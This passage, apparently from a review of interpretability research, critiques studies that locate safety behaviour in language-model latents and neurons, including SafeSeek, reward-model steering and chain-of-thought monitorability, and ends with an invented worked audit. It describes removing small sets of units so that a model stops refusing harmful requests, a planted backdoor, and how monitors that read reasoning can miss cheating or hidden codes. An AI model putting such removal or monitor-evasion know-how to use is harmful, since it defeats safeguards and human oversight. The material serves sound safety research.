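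Fang and colleagues also tried a random forest, a classifier that can combine features, on 10,000 latents. It did about as well, averaging 90.4 and 82.0, but the experiment was unlikely to reveal any benefit from combining latents. Instead of using token labels, they counted a token as unsafe only if the whole text was unsafe and at least one of the three latents with the best individual F1 was active. The forest was therefore trained to classify as safe any harmful tokens that those three latents missed.

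These problems don't rule out using the latents for detection. Test data show how often the detector is right, whether or not the safeguard model uses the 32 latents. The method still reached an F1 of 80 to 85 with latents from the middle or late layers of Qwen3-8B, a general model with no safeguard training, so information about harm can be available in a model without that training. Showing that Qwen3Guard relies on the 32 latents for its own verdicts would still require an intervention.

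### Harm that depends on an image and a text together

A harmless image and a harmless text can be harmful together, as in the traffic-light example. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies this implicit harm in LlavaGuard, a safeguard model, and Qwen3.5-9B, a general one. The data contain benign, explicitly harmful and implicitly harmful image-text pairs.

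In Qwen3.5, a probe on ordinary activations classified 88% of held-out examples correctly. For implicitly harmful image-text pairs, it gave an average probability of implicit harm of 0.81, compared with 0.82 with the image removed. The probe was evidently relying on the wording rather than the combination of image and text.

To look for latents that respond to the combination, Park and colleagues computed

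Δ = a(pair) − a(image alone) − a(text alone) + m,

where a is the latent's activity and m is its average activity on benign pairs. A latent's interaction score is the average size of Δ, ignoring its sign, over implicitly harmful pairs. They scored 16,384 latents and kept the top 512.

The usual measure of interaction is zero for a latent that adds a response to the image and a response to the text. The score uses m where that measure uses the latent's activity with neither input, so it can be nonzero even when there is no interaction. Suppose a latent has an activity of 20 on benign pairs but is silent on implicitly harmful pairs and on their separate parts. Its score is 20, although it has never responded to a harmful combination. A latent that responds whenever the text refers to the image, harmful or not, could also score highly. The score is therefore best treated as a way to choose latents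 for testing, which is how Park and colleagues use it.

The tests use a classifier trained on the latents. Deletion sets top-ranked latents to zero on implicitly harmful pairs. Insertion copies those latents' values from an implicitly harmful pair into a benign one. The table shows the classifier's probability of implicit harm. The percentages in the first column refer to ranked latents that the classifier reads.

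| Latents changed | LlavaGuard, deletion | LlavaGuard, insertion | Qwen3.5, deletion | Qwen3.5, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 9.4% | 88.7% | 9.4% |
| 5% | 0.0% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 47.5% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| 30% | 0.0% | 83.7% | 69.4% | 86.2% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 87.3% | 69.4% | 88.7% |

In LlavaGuard, deletion removes the signal and insertion creates it. In Qwen3.5, deleting a few latents lowers the probability, but deleting more raises it again. The 69.4% may be the classifier's default answer when most of its inputs are zero.

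The classifier is a probe and not part of either model, so these tests show which latents the probe relies on. Silencing LlavaGuard's top-ranked latent, number 15926, had no effect because the classifier doesn't use it. This result doesn't show whether LlavaGuard uses the latent.

Silencing the second-ranked latent, 8180, removed the signal for implicit harm but also left the classifier unable to recognise benign pairs. The best single latent, 1519, ranked only fourteenth. Silencing it lowered the probability of implicit harm to zero and raised the probability of the benign label on benign pairs to one. Making the classifier label every pair benign would produce the same two results, so the test should also include explicitly harmful pairs. In Qwen3.5, every latent or direction tested either failed to suppress the signal or impaired the classification of benign pairs.

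The researchers also tested LlavaGuard's own behaviour by removing the selected latents' directions from its activations while it wrote answers. On 200 pairs that look safe but tend to produce unsafe answers, the share of unsafe answers fell from 95.5% to 92.0% (7 fewer answers) according to one AI judge, and from 91.0% to 83.5% (15 fewer) according to another. The removal caused no measured harm to the answers on 200 safe pairs.

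The direction of the change is also some evidence against the idea that LlavaGuard uses these latents to detect harm, because removing them should then have made its answers less safe. Park and colleagues argue that evaluations should report detection and control separately, and their results support that.

### Changing one latent

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which learn from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and score a language model's answers during its training. They ranked latents by how much each one's activity differed between preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate the top ones for relevance to safety, and kept 32.

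One of these, latent 3389, is active when an answer refuses to help with harm or discourages it. The researchers multiplied its activity by five on 20 pairs about safety and 20 from general chat. The preferred answers' scores rose by 1.04 on average in the safety group and by 0.02 in the chat group. In one safety pair, the preferred answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94, while the rejected answer's score didn't change.

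This shows that the latent can influence the reward. The contrast between the groups is weaker evidence, because multiplying an inactive latent by five has no effect. Any latent that is active mainly in safety text and raises the score would show the same contrast. Amplifying other latents that are active in the same answers would show whether latent 3389 is unusual.

Like the steering tests in the previous section, amplification doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on the latent. Multiplying the latent's activity by five adds four times the usual amount, so if the score responds proportionally, the latent normally contributes about 0.26. Silencing the latent would test this directly and could show whether the model still prefers the safe answer. Shi and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

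In the larger experiment, the researchers reversed the preferences in the 5% of training pairs that the 32 latents marked as most safety-relevant, then trained a new reward model. Its safety score was 71.8, compared with 92.3 for a model trained on the original data, while its chat score stayed about the same. Reversing a random 5% left the safety score at 92.8. The latents are good at finding training pairs that affect the safety score, but this doesn't show that the finished model relies on those latents. Selecting pairs with 64 latents, or with a later layer, lowered the safety score even more, so the effect doesn't depend on these particular 32.

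In *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several vision-language models less likely to comply with harmful requests by fine-tuning them on neutral questions about threatening images. In one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they took the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They found eight that made the original model safer when added and the fine-tuned model less safe when subtracted. Adding the strongest, latent 12, lowered the success rate of attacks by 18% in the original model, and subtracting it raised the rate by 14% in the fine-tuned one.

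An edit that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to have opposite effects in the two directions, so the test helps exclude this common problem. But the two results are not independent, because if adding a direction makes a model safer, subtracting it from a closely related model will often make that model less safe.

Choosing latent 12 from 1,000 candidates adds further uncertainty. If useless latents had a 10% chance of passing each test independently, about ten of the 1,000 would pass both by luck. With a 5% chance, two or three would. The largest of 1,000 measured effects is also likely to be an overestimate, so latent 12 needs another test on new prompts. Some of those prompts should be harmless, because a latent that makes the model refuse everything would also lower the success rate of attacks.

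### What counts as a safety neuron

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier searches for "safety neurons" and safety-related attention heads. Those studies often used scores designed for a particular setting and tended to pick out isolated units, so the meaning of "safety neuron" depended on the score. It also depends on the definition of "neuron". The conventional definition covers only MLP neurons, while *SafeSeek* counts each output of a weight matrix, together with the function that follows it, as a neuron, including those inside attention.

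The paper's own method selects units jointly. It gives every unit an on/off switch and trains the switches on 100 examples to find a small set whose removal stops the model from refusing harmful requests but preserves its other abilities. The table shows the effect of removing such sets from Llama 3.1 8B. The middle columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded, first on requests like those used for the search and then on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test.

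| Units removed | Similar requests | AgentHarm | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 7.9% | 69.7% |
| 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |
| 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |

This is much stronger evidence of reliance than a ranking, and the effect carries over to another benchmark. Comparing the set with random sets of the same size in the same layers would strengthen the evidence further. But no single set is "the" safety circuit, because the set found depends on which units the search may choose. The two neuron percentages may also be fractions of different totals, since the mixed search counts only MLP neurons and the neuron-only search appears to use the broader definition.

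The researchers also looked for a small set of units that can make the model refuse harmful requests without the rest. In Llama, this set has 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, so it differs from the set whose removal stops refusals. No harmful request succeeded with only these units switched on. However, a model stripped of about 99% of its units might produce only nonsense, which would also count as zero successful requests. Yu and colleagues recognise this problem in another experiment, where a variant of their method removed a planted backdoor but left MMLU accuracy at 25.9%, about the score from guessing.

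### What written reasoning reveals about the output

Another way to check a model's behaviour is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, ask how much the reasoning can improve the best possible prediction of Y from the prompt alone. They prove that the gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies

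0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with information in nats. If the reasoning carries no information about Y beyond the prompt, reading it can't help. The upper limit is loose. An information value of 0.01 nats permits a gain of up to 14 percentage points but doesn't guarantee any gain.

Information about the whole output is easier to measure than information about a particular property, but it answers a different question. Since Y depends only on the prompt and the output,

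I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

The reasoning can help only if the left side is positive, but the last term may account for its entire value. Suppose a model writes a program in one of two languages with equal probability, and whether it cheats is independent of the language. If the reasoning identifies the language but gives no hint about cheating, the reasoning carries 1 bit about the output and 0 bits about cheating.

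To estimate I(O; Z | X), Anwar and colleagues generate 16 pieces of reasoning per prompt, each with its output. For each output, they compare the probability the model gives it after the reasoning that preceded it with its average probability across all 16 pieces of reasoning. The estimate is, on average, a lower bound on I(O; Z | X), and it can't exceed the usual InfoNCE ceiling of log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

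A clearly positive value shows that the reasoning and the output are connected in ways the prompt doesn't explain, but not what the connection is about. The model's own probabilities could also reflect a code that no human reader would understand. A value near zero isn't evidence of concealment. If the model writes the same cheating program in all 16 runs, the estimate will be about zero even if every piece of reasoning openly describes the cheating.

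### A worked audit

In this invented example, a team announces that 20 latents carry a chat model's safety behaviour. The team ran 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests through the model and recorded which of the 16,384 latents in layer 18 were active for each. It ranked the latents by mutual information with the label "harmful". A probe on the top 20 distinguishes harmful from harmless requests with 94% accuracy.

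The claim is about what the model does, but the label used as the target describes the request. The model refuses 88% of the harmful requests and 4% of the harmless ones, so even a latent that tracked harm perfectly would carry only 0.61 bits about refusal. The auditors therefore first replace "safety behaviour" with "refusal" and use the model's actual refusals as the target.

The candidates all come from one layer and one autoencoder, so attention heads, other layers and anything the autoencoder fails to capture could not be selected. The auditors keep the list but name the layer in the claim.

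The plug-in estimator is adequate for on/off latents and a yes/no target. With 800 independent requests, its bias is about 0.001 bits. A threshold of 0.020 bits would keep the chance of any false positive among all the latents below 5%, and the weakest of the 20 latents scored 0.11 bits.

But the samples are not independent, because they come from 40 templates that the team filled in 20 times each. If a latent responds only to the template, there are in effect 40 samples. A latent that is active for half the templates would then have to match the label on 36 of the 40 to pass the same test. The auditors collect 3,000 separately written requests, half of them harmful, and use one third for ranking, one third for training probes and one third for testing. Of the original 20 latents, 17 carry detectable information about refusal and 11 are still in the top 20.

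The team considered latents only one at a time. The auditors also test all pairs among the 200 latents that feed most strongly into the next layer's attention heads. The result for one pair replicates on fresh data. One latent in that pair responds to names of medicines and the other to a stated medical purpose. Neither passed the test alone, and the original ranking missed both.

To test the 20 latents jointly, the auditors train probes to predict refusal on new requests. A probe on the 20 latents reaches 89% accuracy, compared with an average of 71% for random sets of 20 latents that are active equally often. A probe on all the latents reaches 96%, and one on all except the 20 reaches 95%. The 20 are unusually informative, but almost all of their information about refusal is also available elsewhere in the layer.

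Finally, the auditors replace the latents' activity with activity from other, harmless requests and test the model on 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests.

| Latents overwritten | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 4% | 68% |
| The selected 20 | 61% | 3% | 67% |
| Random 20, equally active | 87% | 4% | 68% |
| The selected 20 and the next 180 | 12% | 2% | 63% |
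| Random 200, equally active | 84% | 4% | 65% |

Overwriting the 20 selected latents lowers refusals by 27 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The auditors read 100 of the answers that replaced refusals and find that 93 are coherent attempts to help, so the model isn't just producing nonsense. Setting the latents to zero instead gives a similar result. When the auditors overwrite one latent at a time, three lower refusals by 4 to 9 points and the others have no clear effect. With requests in German, overwriting all 20 lowers refusals only from 85% to 80%.

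At most, the team can claim that, for English requests like those tested, the model partly relies on these 20 latents in layer 18 to refuse harmful requests. Overwriting them lowers the refusal rate from 88% to 61%, with little effect on harmless requests or general knowledge. The team can't claim that the latents are responsible for the model's safety behaviour as a whole, because the model still refuses most harmful requests without them.
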